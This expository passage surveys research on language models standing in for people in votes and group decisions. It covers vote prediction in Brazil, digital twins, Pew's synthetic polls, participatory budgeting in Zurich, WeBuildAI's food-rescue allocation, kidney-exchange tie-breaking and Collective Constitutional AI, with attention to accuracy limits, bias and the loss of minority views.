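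GPT-4o mini agreed with the experts less often, on average, as a trustee than as a delegate. As a trustee, it supported allowing genetically modified food on behalf of every voter, but also supported banning it on behalf of 97% of them. Fulay and colleagues suspect that the model was too weak to estimate benefits reliably. The larger model in each pair generally showed a bigger gap between delegate and trustee, but all four models are now old, and it isn't known whether the gap is even larger in newer ones.

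Another problem is that the voters are not real. GPT-4o wrote their biographies and a language model guessed their votes, so the 19% figure for Republicans may partly reflect the models' stereotype of a Republican. Nobody can ask Maria how she would have voted, or whether universal healthcare turned out to be good for her. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest repeating the experiment with real people, who could also say whether they would want a trustee once they understood that it might vote against them.

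## Prediction studies: how well models guess people's choices and votes

A method that predicts individual votes more accurately can predict the overall result less accurately. Suppose 100 people are about to vote on a proposal, and a model can estimate only that each has a 60% chance of voting yes. If it predicts the more likely answer for everyone, it gets about 60 people right but predicts a vote of 100 to 0. If it draws each vote at random with those odds, it gets only about 52 people right (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%) but predicts a vote of about 60 to 40.

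How much this matters depends on the aggregation rule. Under majority voting, the proposal passes with either method. If the group instead divides a fund in proportion to the votes, the 40 people who would vote no get nothing under the first method and roughly their proportional share under the second.

Whether 60% is good also depends on how consistently people repeat their own answers. Researchers measure this *test-retest consistency* by asking the same people the same questions again later. If 60 of the 100 people always say yes and 40 always say no, everyone is perfectly consistent, and a stand-in that is right 60% of the time could improve a lot. But if each person randomly says yes 60% of the time, they repeat their own answer only 52% of the time. Always guessing yes then predicts people's votes better than their own earlier votes do, and asking them more questions wouldn't help.

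### Brazilian voters and 67 proposals

*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) tested whether language models could predict people's choices between policy proposals. In an augmented democracy, citizens would have software agents that could vote for them on separate policies, so they wouldn't have to choose between whole party programmes. The study used 8,719 choices made by 267 volunteers on the website Brazucracia during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The volunteers saw pairs of proposals and picked the one they preferred in each. The 67 proposals came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro, and some appeared in both.

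The researchers trained the models on half of the participants. Each training example described a person and one of their choices. One described a 26-year-old liberal man with a master's degree, living in Rio de Janeiro, who preferred action against tax evasion to more privatisation. The researchers showed the models each pair of options in both orders, because language models can favour the option that comes first. They then had six models predict the choices of the other half of the participants from their descriptions alone.

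Llama 2 correctly predicted which of two proposals a participant would choose 76.7% of the time, compared with 70.4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 69.4% for Mistral, 69.3% for Falcon and 50% for random guessing. Gudiño and colleagues also compared the models with a *bundle rule*, which assumes that people always back the proposals of their own side's candidate. The models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons, which covered six models, left-wing and right-wing participants, and each candidate's proposals. For left-wing participants and Lula's proposals, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model was right at least 80% of the time. The rule makes no prediction when both proposals come from the same candidate, but the models predicted those choices with 65% to 77% accuracy.

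So the models had learned more than party loyalty, though not necessarily much about individuals. The training choices covered the same 67 proposals as the test, so a model could do well by learning which proposals most people like. Some evidence supports this explanation, as changing which personal details the models received had little effect on how well they estimated the whole group's preferences. A harder benchmark would be a rule that always picks whichever proposal was more popular in the training half.

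Gudiño and colleagues estimate a test-retest reliability of 95.4% for the preferences of the whole sample. That figure doesn't measure how often one person would repeat a choice, so nobody can say how close 76.7% is to the best possible score.

### Estimating the whole group from a few people

The Brazil study also tested collective fidelity. Gudiño and colleagues calculated each proposal's *win rate*, the share of its comparisons that it won. This measure is closely related to the Borda count. They then used R² to measure how well the win rates in a small sample matched those among all 267 participants. An R² of 100% means a perfect linear match.

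A random 5% of the participants, about 13 people, gave an R² of about 30%. The researchers trained a model on those people and used it to predict the choices of a fifth of the others. Adding these predictions raised R² to about 75%. With a quarter of the participants, the gain was 7 to 10 points. The gains were larger when a model also learned from some of each person's own choices.

This is a considerable improvement for a developer who can survey only a few people. But R² does not fall if a model exaggerates differences between proposals by the same factor. If the true win rates range from 40% to 60% and the predicted ones from 10% to 90%, R² can still be 100%. A model could therefore rank the proposals correctly while greatly overstating narrow preferences, much as always guessing yes turns a 60–40 split into 100–0.

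These models are now old. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) reprints the study with the same six models. Most of the evidence on newer models comes from surveys in the United States.

### How much a two-hour interview adds

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their life story and their views on social issues. The participants then took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. In the study's latest version, Claude Opus 5.5 answers as each participant without having seen their answers to the questions it has to predict.

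| Method | Correct answers on the survey |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 35% |
| Giving everyone the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Opus 5.5 with demographic details only | 60.4% |
| Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4% |
| Opus 5.5 with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| A smaller model with the same information, also trained on other participants' answers to these questions | 75.2% |
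| The participants' own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on demographic details were only about one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. Using the interview and survey answers together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of that guess and the consistency of people's own answers.

Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by the test-retest figure. In this case that gives 92%, but predicting the most common answer for everyone would score 75% on the same measure. The model's improvement over that simple guess is more informative than the 92% alone.

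Much of the benefit came from a small part of each interview. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' assumption that each additional piece of information helps a stand-in less than the one before. Three of the researchers on Park's study founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of people, after they had collected the data and done the first analyses.

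### Digital twins on unfamiliar questions

In this research, a *digital twin* is a language model that answers questions as a particular person, using a large amount of data about them. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) describes a public dataset for building digital twins, which contains 2,058 Americans' answers to about 500 questions on their personality, economic preferences and other traits. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the basic twins were 71.7% accurate, which is about 88% of how consistently people gave the same answers when asked again.

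Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave these twins a harder test. They invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how likely they would be to apply for a particular job, and gave the twins the same questions. An answer's accuracy is

1 − distance between the two answers / range of the scale

so if a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. The researchers also calculated the correlation across people for each outcome, which is high if the people who give higher answers have twins that do so too.

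| Information about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, with random answers | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| None, with a language model's answers | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic details | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

Random answers get 62.9%, so the twins' 74.8% accuracy is only 11.9 points better than chance. Giving the model a person's 500 answers did not make it significantly more accurate than giving it 14 demographic details. It did raise the correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones, but a correlation of 0.20 means that the twins account for only about 4% of the differences between people. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. They calculate that a full set of twins estimated the group's average answer about as well as asking ten real people would.

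The closest benchmark is the original survey's test-retest consistency of roughly 82%, but that is for different questions. People's inconsistency would lower the correlations somewhat, but it can't explain why 500 answers were hardly more useful than 14, since every method was tested on the same people.

A newer model may partly explain the difference from Park and colleagues' results, but the questions probably matter too. Park and colleagues removed questions that duplicated the interview, but the interviews still directly answered about one question in ten and allowed the answer to be inferred for about four in ten. Peng and colleagues' new studies covered topics further from the information the twins had. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) also warns that a low average error doesn't show that a model has captured an individual. In its personality tests, many models stayed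 close to typical human scores.

### Predicting how much someone gives

Park and colleagues' participants also played five economic games with real money: the dictator game, both roles in the trust game, the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. Of the tests in this research, these games come closest to testing whether a stand-in can learn someone's social preferences from a conversation. The next table gives the average difference between predicted and actual choices, with the choices in each game scaled from 0 to 1.

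| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 0.39 |
| Predicting the average choice for everyone | 0.28 |
| Opus 5.5 with demographic details only | 0.27 |
| Opus 5.5 with the interview | 0.28 |
| Opus 5.5 with the interview and survey answers | 0.29 |
| The smaller trained model with the same information | 0.24 |
| The participants' own choices two weeks later | 0.21 |

The interview and survey answers made predictions of attitudes much more accurate, but they didn't improve predictions of choices in the games. Predicting the average choice for everyone worked just as well. In a dictator game with €10, an error of 0.29 would mean missing the person's choice by €2.90 on average.

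People were also fairly inconsistent. Their choices changed by an average of 0.21 over two weeks, which left limited room for any method to beat the average. Even a stand-in that copied someone's earlier choice exactly would often differ from their next one.

The smaller trained model did better than predicting the average choice, but it did so by predicting the same answer for nearly everyone. This can work because the average isn't always the best single guess when predictions are scored by their distance from people's actual choices. Suppose 60 people give €5 out of €10 and 40 give nothing. Predicting the average, €3, for everyone gives an average error of €2.40, while predicting €5 for everyone gives €2.00. The score improves, but none of the predictions match the 40 people who gave nothing.

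Opus 5.5's simulated people leaned towards the choices that would earn them the most money, and the interviews didn't correct this. Most language models lean the other way when they play dictator games as themselves. Training the smaller model on other people's choices reversed the bias, and its simulated people contributed too much. Either error would be a problem for a model that had to divide money with a stranger on someone's behalf.

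Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how those values affect their behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. They propose testing whether hypothetical choices between allocations for oneself and others would help. Klockmann and colleagues trained a random forest on real choices of this kind, and it did predict better than a simple guess. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the forest had to predict choices very similar to those it had learned from. Still, if a developer wants to know how someone would divide money, a few dozen such choices are probably more useful than an interview about that person's life.

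### Who the models get wrong

Twins can also be wrong about whole groups. In Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), twins based on Claude Opus 4.6 answered nearly 300 questions from three recent surveys of American adults. Their results differed from the real ones by 12 percentage points on average, and by more than 15 points on about 28% of the questions. Each twin had one real respondent as its counterpart (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2026), so the gap can't come from sampling different people. Individual inconsistency should also largely average out over thousands of respondents.

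The average error was 16.1 points for Republicans and 13.6 for Democrats, including people who lean towards each party. It was 15.1 for Black adults, 13.9 for Hispanic adults, 13.5 for Asian adults and 12.5 for White adults. Both parties' errors are larger than the 12.4 points for the whole sample, which suggests that some of the errors cancelled out when Pew combined the parties. This would happen if the twins overstated the differences between Republicans and Democrats. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups.

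Some of the errors about Republicans came from out-of-date information. Real approval of President Trump fell from 37% in January 2026 to 34% in April, while Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) reports that the twins' approval stayed at 46%. The twins were close to right about Democrats, but they still put approval among Republicans at 88% after it had fallen to 69%. A twin voting on behalf of someone who had recently changed their mind could well cast the vote that person would have cast a year earlier.

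In the Brazil study, all six models predicted liberals more accurately than conservatives and centrists, and people with a college education more accurately than people without one, even when trained on equal numbers from each group. Such gaps can also arise because some groups answer less consistently than others. When Park and colleagues used only demographic details, the accuracy of their predictions varied by 7.9 points between political groups. With interview and survey answers, it varied by 5.2 points, the same as the difference in the groups' own test-retest consistency. Researchers would need to know how consistent each group in the Brazil study is to work out how much of the gap comes from the models.

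Better information doesn't always improve predictions equally for all groups. In Park and colleagues' study, the same answers narrowed the gaps between education groups and between income groups, but widened the gap between people who attend religious services more and less often from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

### When minority views disappear

Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) contains real cases of the 100-to-0 problem. Asked whether the United States or China benefits more from trade between them, 98% of the twins said China. Among the real respondents, 42% said China, 10% said the United States, 24% said both benefit equally and 19% weren't sure. If a group would act on this view only with majority support, relying on the twins would have led it to the wrong decision.

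The twins also chose the ends of some scales less often than real respondents did. Asked how well "keeps his promises" describes Trump, 40% of real respondents said "not at all well", but only 3% of the twins did. A twin that answers "not too well" instead of "not at all well" is only one step off, but together such errors hide how strongly people feel. This would matter most for an aggregation rule that uses the strength of people's preferences.

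Richer information about people reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In Park and colleagues' study, simulated survey answers had 70% of the real spread when based on demographic details and 87% when based on the interview and survey answers. The simulations also tied people's attitudes too closely to their ideology. The average correlation between the two was 0.26 among the real participants, compared with 0.57 in simulations based on demographic details and 0.38 in those based on the richer data. As a result, the simulations included too few people whose views don't fit the usual pattern for their side, such as conservatives who agree with liberals on one issue.

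### Voting on a city budget

Votes can also become less varied when models vote in people's place. In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget. *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) used data from an experiment in which 180 students in Zurich voted on 24 proposed city projects with a budget of 60,000 Swiss francs. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 cast 180 votes each. In some versions, the models received a description of one real student for each vote, including the student's district, how much they liked nature, culture and transport projects, and how much they cared about cost.

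In the main version of the vote, everyone chose exactly five projects. Yang and colleagues measured the similarity between a model's ballot and the student's by dividing the number of projects on both ballots by the number on at least one. Ballots that share two of their five projects score 2/8 = 0.25, and ballots that share three score 3/7 ≈ 0.43. For the collective result, they used Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings of the projects and ranges from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders).

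| Who voted | Overlap with the student's ballot | τ with the students' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | about 0.13 | about 0 |
| Llama 2 | 0.14 | −0.04 |
| Llama 2 with descriptions | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 with descriptions | 0.30 | 0.54 |

With descriptions, GPT-4 typically matched two or three of a student's five choices. A τ of 0.54 means that it put about 77% of all pairs of projects in the same order as the students did. For comparison, the students' own collective rankings had an average τ of 0.81 across four kinds of ballot, or agreement on about 90% of pairs. This shows how stable the group's ranking was when the type of ballot changed, not how consistently individuals would vote if asked again.

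GPT-4's votes were less stable. Reversing the projects' identification numbers moved some of its lowest-ranked projects up. Each vote still came with a plausible justification, so checking the explanations one at a time would not have revealed the instability.

Yang and colleagues also adjusted the models' *temperature*, which controls how random their answers are. For GPT-4 without descriptions, raising it from 1 to 1.5 increased the average difference between ballots from 0.44 to 0.67, while τ fell only slightly, from 0.39 to 0.37. The group looks more varied, as it does when votes are drawn at random in the 60–40 example, but a student with an unusual preference is no better represented.

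Describing the students' personal preferences to GPT-4 also led it to vote more self-interestedly than they did. The students gave nearly half of their votes to projects in their own district and favourite category, and GPT-4 favoured these projects even more. Yang and colleagues think the students were also considering the wider community, though some may simply have wanted projects in parts of the city where they study or meet friends.

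Without an AI to vote for them, even an imperfect one, some people may not vote at all. *Generative AI voting* (2024), a later study of participatory budgeting, therefore also measures how much the outcome changes when people abstain. It concludes that fair collective choice can withstand the models' biases and inconsistencies.

### Replacing people in a discussion

Votes are easy to compare, but an AI standing in for a person may also have to argue. Jarrett and colleagues applied their outcome test to real discussions in the United Kingdom, where groups of three to five people had critiqued a draft joint statement before a language model revised it. They trained other language models to write the critiques in the participants' place.

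Their data came from 1,662 discussions with 2,290 people. They trained models of two sizes on data from 1,828 of the participants and tested them on the other 462, who had discussed different questions. The models received the question, the participant's opinion and the draft statement, and sometimes more information about the participant.

In one discussion of a wealth tax, the participant accepted some form of the tax but worried that a severe one would drive wealthy people abroad. Before training, the larger model wrote that it was unclear why there should be such a tax. After training, it agreed with the draft but said the tax shouldn't be so severe that people left, which is close to the participant's view.

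Jarrett and colleagues then had the revised statement written again, replacing one participant's critique, or everyone's, with model-written critiques. A separate model estimated how much the replaced participants would agree with each version. Their estimated agreement fell significantly when an untrained model wrote the critiques, but little or not at all when a trained model did, even if it wrote all of them.

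Replacing just one participant was an easy test. When another language model compared the new statements with the originals, even the weakest stand-in scored only 13 points below the ceiling. When stand-ins replaced everyone, the weakest scored 30 points below it, and the larger trained model did clearly better. Jarrett and colleagues think replacing one participant matters less because the model that writes the statements tends to ignore unusual critiques. If so, a real participant with an unusual objection may also have little influence.

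The stand-ins also had a lot of help, because each had the written opinion of the person it replaced, and the model that wrote the draft had already used the whole group's real opinions. The estimated agreement covered only the people whom stand-ins had replaced, so when just one person was replaced, this measure would have missed any harm to the others. The ceiling came from comparing the original statement with itself. A fairer benchmark would come from having the same people write their critiques again on another day, since that could also change the statement.

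## Systems built for real decisions

Mistakes by a system that makes real decisions can affect the people it represents, unlike mistakes in a prediction study. Its builders also have to settle who gets a vote, how much each vote counts, and what to do when a person disagrees with the model that stands in for her. Most of the well-documented systems are pilots that produced a simulation or a recommendation, and very few have made binding choices on people's behalf.

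### Sharing out donated food

Volunteers for 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, drive surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Staff used to choose the recipient of each donation by hand, and on a busy day one person could have more than a hundred donations to place. They often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. Choosing the nearest recipient saves volunteers time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so it can send less food to the places that need it most.

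Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, spent a year designing an algorithm for these choices with the people involved. Their 23 participants were three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (one of them a couple who took part together) and six donors. Each had their own stand-in, and the stand-ins voted on every donation, which makes this a working example of virtual democracy. The process had five steps:

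1. Each participant looked at 40 to 50 pairs of invented organisations and chose which should get a donation. The organisations differed in travel time, number of clients, local poverty, income and access to fresh food, and how recently and how often they had received donations. An algorithm then estimated how much weight the participant put on each factor.
2. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rule, for example by giving points for a high poverty rate. Thirteen participants then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain the first model.
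3. These fifteen saw graphs of both models, without being told which was which, along with the cases where the models disagreed with each other or with them. They then picked the one that better represented their views.
4. For each donation, every participant's model ranked all the eligible organisations, and the Borda count combined the rankings. Lee and colleagues chose this rule partly because it tolerates errors in the models, as Kahng and colleagues had shown.
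5. A member of staff would see the top twelve organisations, with an explanation of how each group had ranked them, and make the final choice.

#### Which model people chose

Fourteen participants answered 50 new comparisons to test the trained models against their handwritten rules. The trained models matched 83% of their answers on average, with a range of 56% to 94%, and the handwritten rules matched 78%. Of the fifteen participants who chose between the two, ten preferred the trained model and five preferred their own rule.

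One man from a shelter and food pantry chose his own rule over the trained model, although the rule matched only 76% of his answers and the model matched 90%. He thought a policy should come from principles, and he didn't trust his case-by-case answers. His rule scores worse on the usual measure of individual fidelity, but that measure can't account for his reason for choosing it.

A staff member, by contrast, chose the trained model over her own rule. Her rule favoured poor areas, but when comparing pairs she gave more weight to practical matters such as travel time. She found the rule appealing as an ideal but thought the practical factors mattered most. Lee and colleagues suspect that the method itself influences what people say they want, since writing rules encourages abstract thinking, while comparing pairs makes people think of real organisations and journeys.

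The other eight participants left before they could make this choice, but their trained models still voted. Those models correctly predicted about 82% of held-back answers, so they were probably no worse than the rest. But over a third of the voting models represented people who had not compared them with an alternative.

#### Whose votes counted most

All but one of the participants who gave an opinion thought a person's influence should depend on their role. The researchers averaged the participants' suggestions and divided each group's votes equally among its members.

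| Group | Models | Group's share of the votes | Share per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3% |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0% |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2% |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8% |

One staff member therefore had about as much influence as five recipient organisations. Participants justified this by saying staff ran the service and knew the most about it. Even donors gave their own group little weight, because their involvement ends when the food leaves the building.

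The people who ate the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues left them out because they generally didn't know how the service worked and the charity had no way to contact them. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead, and the stand-ins represented those staff. The study had no way to check how well the staff represented the people who ate the food.

#### What the algorithm would have done

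The researchers ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations the charity had received over five months in 2018. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if one organisation gets them all.

| | Staff's actual choices | Algorithm's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share going to the half of organisations that got the least | about 5% | about 20% |
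| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |

So the algorithm spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poorer areas, and volunteers would have driven slightly less. Choosing recipients at random would have spread the food even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32, but would not have favoured the poorer areas.

These gains may be somewhat optimistic. The simulation included only some of the constraints that staff face, including opening hours and the types of food each organisation accepted. It also didn't simulate a staff member choosing from the list of twelve, and someone who kept picking familiar names could undo part of the improvement. When Lee and colleagues published, they planned to use the system in the field but had not yet done so.

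The simulation also doesn't measure collective fidelity, because the 23 participants never allocated donations together and so made no group decision to compare with the algorithm's. The closest comparison is with the staff's past choices, and the algorithm's choices differed greatly from those even though staff had nearly half the votes. This may be partly because past choices were a poor guide to what the staff wanted. Lee and colleagues say the skewed distribution wasn't a deliberate strategy and came partly from people remembering the organisations they had used recently. A stand-in that learned from the charity's records would have copied that habit.

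#### What participants thought

Participants generally considered the algorithm fair and trusted it because so many people had helped to build it. One described the Borda count as "very democratic". These opinions are fairly weak support for the Borda count, because the researchers had chosen it in advance and some participants said they couldn't think of an alternative.

Seeing one another's models also changed some opinions. A staff member who had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives found that many didn't. A volunteer learned that the staff gave little weight to poverty, income and food access, the factors she cared about most. She still called the algorithm fair, but she trusted the charity less. She also wondered whether others had put as much thought into their models as she had. Nearly everyone was glad that a person would make the final decision.

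### Choosing between kidney patients

Some people who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate one but isn't a medical match. In a kidney exchange, these patients swap donors, and an algorithm finds the swaps. Sometimes different sets of swaps would help the same number of patients. For example, if one patient and her donor could swap with either of two other pairs, two patients would get a kidney either way, but the patient in the remaining pair would miss out. A standard algorithm chooses between such options more or less arbitrarily.

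Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used the public's judgments to break such ties. They first asked 100 online workers which patient characteristics should and shouldn't count. Age was the most popular. 80 people said it should count and 10 said it shouldn't, although the researchers had mentioned it as an example. They kept age and two kinds of health characteristic.

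Another 289 people then compared eight invented patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had been a light or heavy drinker before the diagnosis, and was either otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. Everyone judged all 28 possible pairs. The researchers pooled the 8,092 answers and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to get a score for each type of patient. (These scores correspond to e^r in the earlier formula.)

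The healthy 30-year-old light drinker got a score of 1. The same patient with a history of skin cancer got 0.24, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with a history of skin cancer got 0.003.

A score of 1 against 0.24 means that people would choose the first patient about 81% of the time (1 / 1.24). It doesn't mean that her life is worth four times as much, since a large majority can have only a mild preference. Freedman and colleagues therefore didn't let the scores override the number of transplants, so their algorithm would never pass over two low-scoring patients to save one high-scoring patient. It first finds the largest number of patients it can help, then picks the solution with the highest total score among those that help that many.

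The researchers tested whether the size of the scores mattered by replacing them with almost equal numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993. The simulated matches hardly changed. The matches depended on the order of the patients, so the usual difficulty of measuring how strongly people feel makes little difference in this system.

Tie-breaking had large effects on some patients in simulations of five years of matching. The standard algorithm found a match for about 62% of each type of patient. The new one matched about the same share of patients overall, but it matched the highest-scoring type nearly twice as often as the lowest. Almost all of the change affected pairs who were already hard to match because the patient had blood type O or the donor had type AB.

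No patient, donor or surgeon helped to set these scores or check the results, and Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using them in a real exchange. They say a real system would need expert advice and input from everyone with a stake in it. Committees already make moral choices when they set priorities in real exchanges, often in ways that are hard for outsiders to follow, so the realistic alternative to public judgments is a committee's judgment. One drawback of pooling everyone's answers is that the ten people who said age shouldn't count had no effect on the final system, which uses age for every patient.

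### Whether people give the same answer twice

Freedman and colleagues asked each person about each pair only once. If people's answers vary from day to day, a system built this way could reflect a passing mood. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether answers vary by giving people the same kidney cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Individuals almost never changed their answers in cases where nearly everyone agreed, but in controversial cases they departed from their usual answer about 10% to 18% of the time.

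Those studies had only 30 and 82 participants. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people, who each completed three to five sessions. Six cases came up twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their characteristics shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats. Participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case.

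If someone's answers to a case vary at random and she gives her usual answer 80% of the time, even a perfect model of her preferences can't predict more than 80% of her answers. A developer who asks her only once has a one in five chance of recording the answer she usually rejects.

People were less consistent when a case was close by their own standards or when they took more characteristics into account, and slightly less consistent when they took longer to decide, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the variation. An AI system that decides for someone therefore has the least reliable evidence about the hard cases, where copying that person's judgment matters most.

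#### Changing one's mind or getting tired

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session, to see whether people were changing the way they decided. They divided participants by whether their answers and their models were more or less stable than the median. A neural network trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For the unstable group, predictions usually got worse as time passed after training.

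Even the more stable participants changed a little over the sessions, relying on fewer characteristics and giving more weight to the one they cared about most. They may have been working out what they really thought, or they may have been getting tired of reading about kidney patients. An AI deciding for them should follow their later answers in the first case and their earlier answers in the second. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from the choices alone, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons.

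One volunteer at the food charity noticed that she had sometimes favoured larger organisations and sometimes smaller ones. When she wrote her scoring rule, she decided that size shouldn't matter, and she then used new comparisons to check whether she could stick to that. The researchers had asked her to explain her thinking, and her explanation makes this look more like a considered change of mind than noise.

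People's reasons can also show that a model has the wrong form. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people about kidney cases. Half used cut-offs or other rules that a simple weighted sum can't represent. For example, someone might ignore a patient's drinking unless it was very heavy. Four people changed their opinions during the interview, and six weren't confident in their judgments. Some researchers are trying to build people's decision rules into the models. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) uses Boerstler and colleagues' data alongside simulated decision-makers, one of which gives each extra year of life less weight than the one before.

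#### What instability means for a group

A group's decision can be much more stable than its members' answers. Suppose 70% of people usually prefer patient A to patient B, and everyone gives the opposite of their usual answer 15% of the time. On a given day, about 64% will choose A (0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.15). That is a smaller majority than 70%, but in a large group A will almost certainly still win. Freedman and colleagues' ranking of the eight patients could therefore be fairly reliable even if many individual answers weren't.

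As with prediction errors in virtual democracy, the variation in people's answers cancels out only if it is independent from person to person. It won't be if everybody simplifies in the same way as they get tired, for example by looking only at age. Boerstler and colleagues measured the stability of individuals' judgments and not of the group's overall judgment, so it is unclear how much of the variation cancels out. All of these studies also asked members of the public about hypothetical patients, over a couple of weeks at most. People's views could well change more over the several years that a real allocation system might run.

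### Training a chatbot on the public's principles

A chatbot answers questions on almost anything, whereas an exchange or a charity makes one kind of decision. *Collective Constitutional AI* describes a 2023 project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 American adults what principles a chatbot should follow.

Anthropic trains its models partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution, so changing the list changes what the models learn. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to the principles. A model then uses the same principles to judge which of two answers is better, and these judgments replace some of the human ratings that developers would otherwise collect.

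Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, so a typical participant voted on only a small fraction of the statements. Polis sorted the voters into two groups with different patterns of opinion. The organisers then favoured statements that had support in both. Apart from a small correction for statements with few votes, the score for this is

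share of group 1 who agree × share of group 2 who agree

Suppose group 1 has 900 people and group 2 has 100. If 95% of the first group and 30% of the second agree with a statement, 88.5% of all participants support it, but its score is only about 0.29. A statement that 70% of each group supports scores higher, at 0.49. The rule protects a minority from a large majority, but it also means a principle most people want can lose.

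One proposed statement put the common good ahead of individual preferences and rights, and another put individual liberty and responsibility ahead of collective welfare. Neither got enough support across the two groups, so the organisers left both out. The constitution therefore did not address one of the main questions an AI faces when the interests of the person it acts for conflict with other people's. A chatbot trained on it still has to respond in such cases, and will probably rely on the constitution's other principles and its own default values.

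#### The organisers' choices

The organisers made many of the decisions themselves. They limited the sample to Americans and screened for some familiarity with AI. They wrote the first statements to start the discussion, removed statements they considered irrelevant, hateful or unworkable, and merged those that said similar things. They also decided how much agreement a statement needed, and rewrote the successful ones as instructions for comparing two answers. Each decision is defensible, but another team could have produced a different constitution from the same public.

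About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in the one Anthropic had written. The public put more emphasis on balanced, objective information and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one model on each constitution. The two did about equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and people who chatted with them found them similarly helpful and harmless. The models' answers also reflected similar political views. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes that covers nine categories, including age, race and disability.

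These tests show that public input didn't make the model less capable, and may have made it fairer in one respect. Finding out whether it behaved as the participants wanted would require asking them to judge its answers. The model was also a research project, and the clearest effect on a released product came in 2024, when Anthropic said it had added a principle about respecting disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models and credited this project as the source. The company, rather than the public, made the decision to adopt that principle.

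### Agents that act for named people

Unlike these systems, Anthropic's Project Deal included a market in which the agents' deals were binding. The stakes were small, and the buyers and sellers all worked for Anthropic, which made the agents. People's fairness ratings did not reflect the worse prices that the weaker model got them, so a trial with members of the public would need a better safeguard than participants' satisfaction.

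Trials that involve political opinions have stayed further from binding decisions. Lazar and Manuali describe *Generative Social Choice* (Fish and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-4 predicts how each participant would judge unseen statements and writes new ones intended to be popular. The system then selects a short list to represent the whole group. When the researchers showed participants the list, 84% said the statement assigned to them captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally". This is a more direct check than most studies attempt, because the people being represented judged the result themselves. But a participant can be happy with her own statement and still object to the list as a whole, or to a law based on it.

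Lazar and Manuali also describe a project by Konya and colleagues (2023) that kept people involved for longer. Participants discussed a topic online, and a language model drafted policies from the points that divided them least. The organisers picked some of these drafts, experts refined them, and the public then voted on each policy and on the whole set. The vote let participants reject what the model had written, but the organisers had already decided which drafts they would see.

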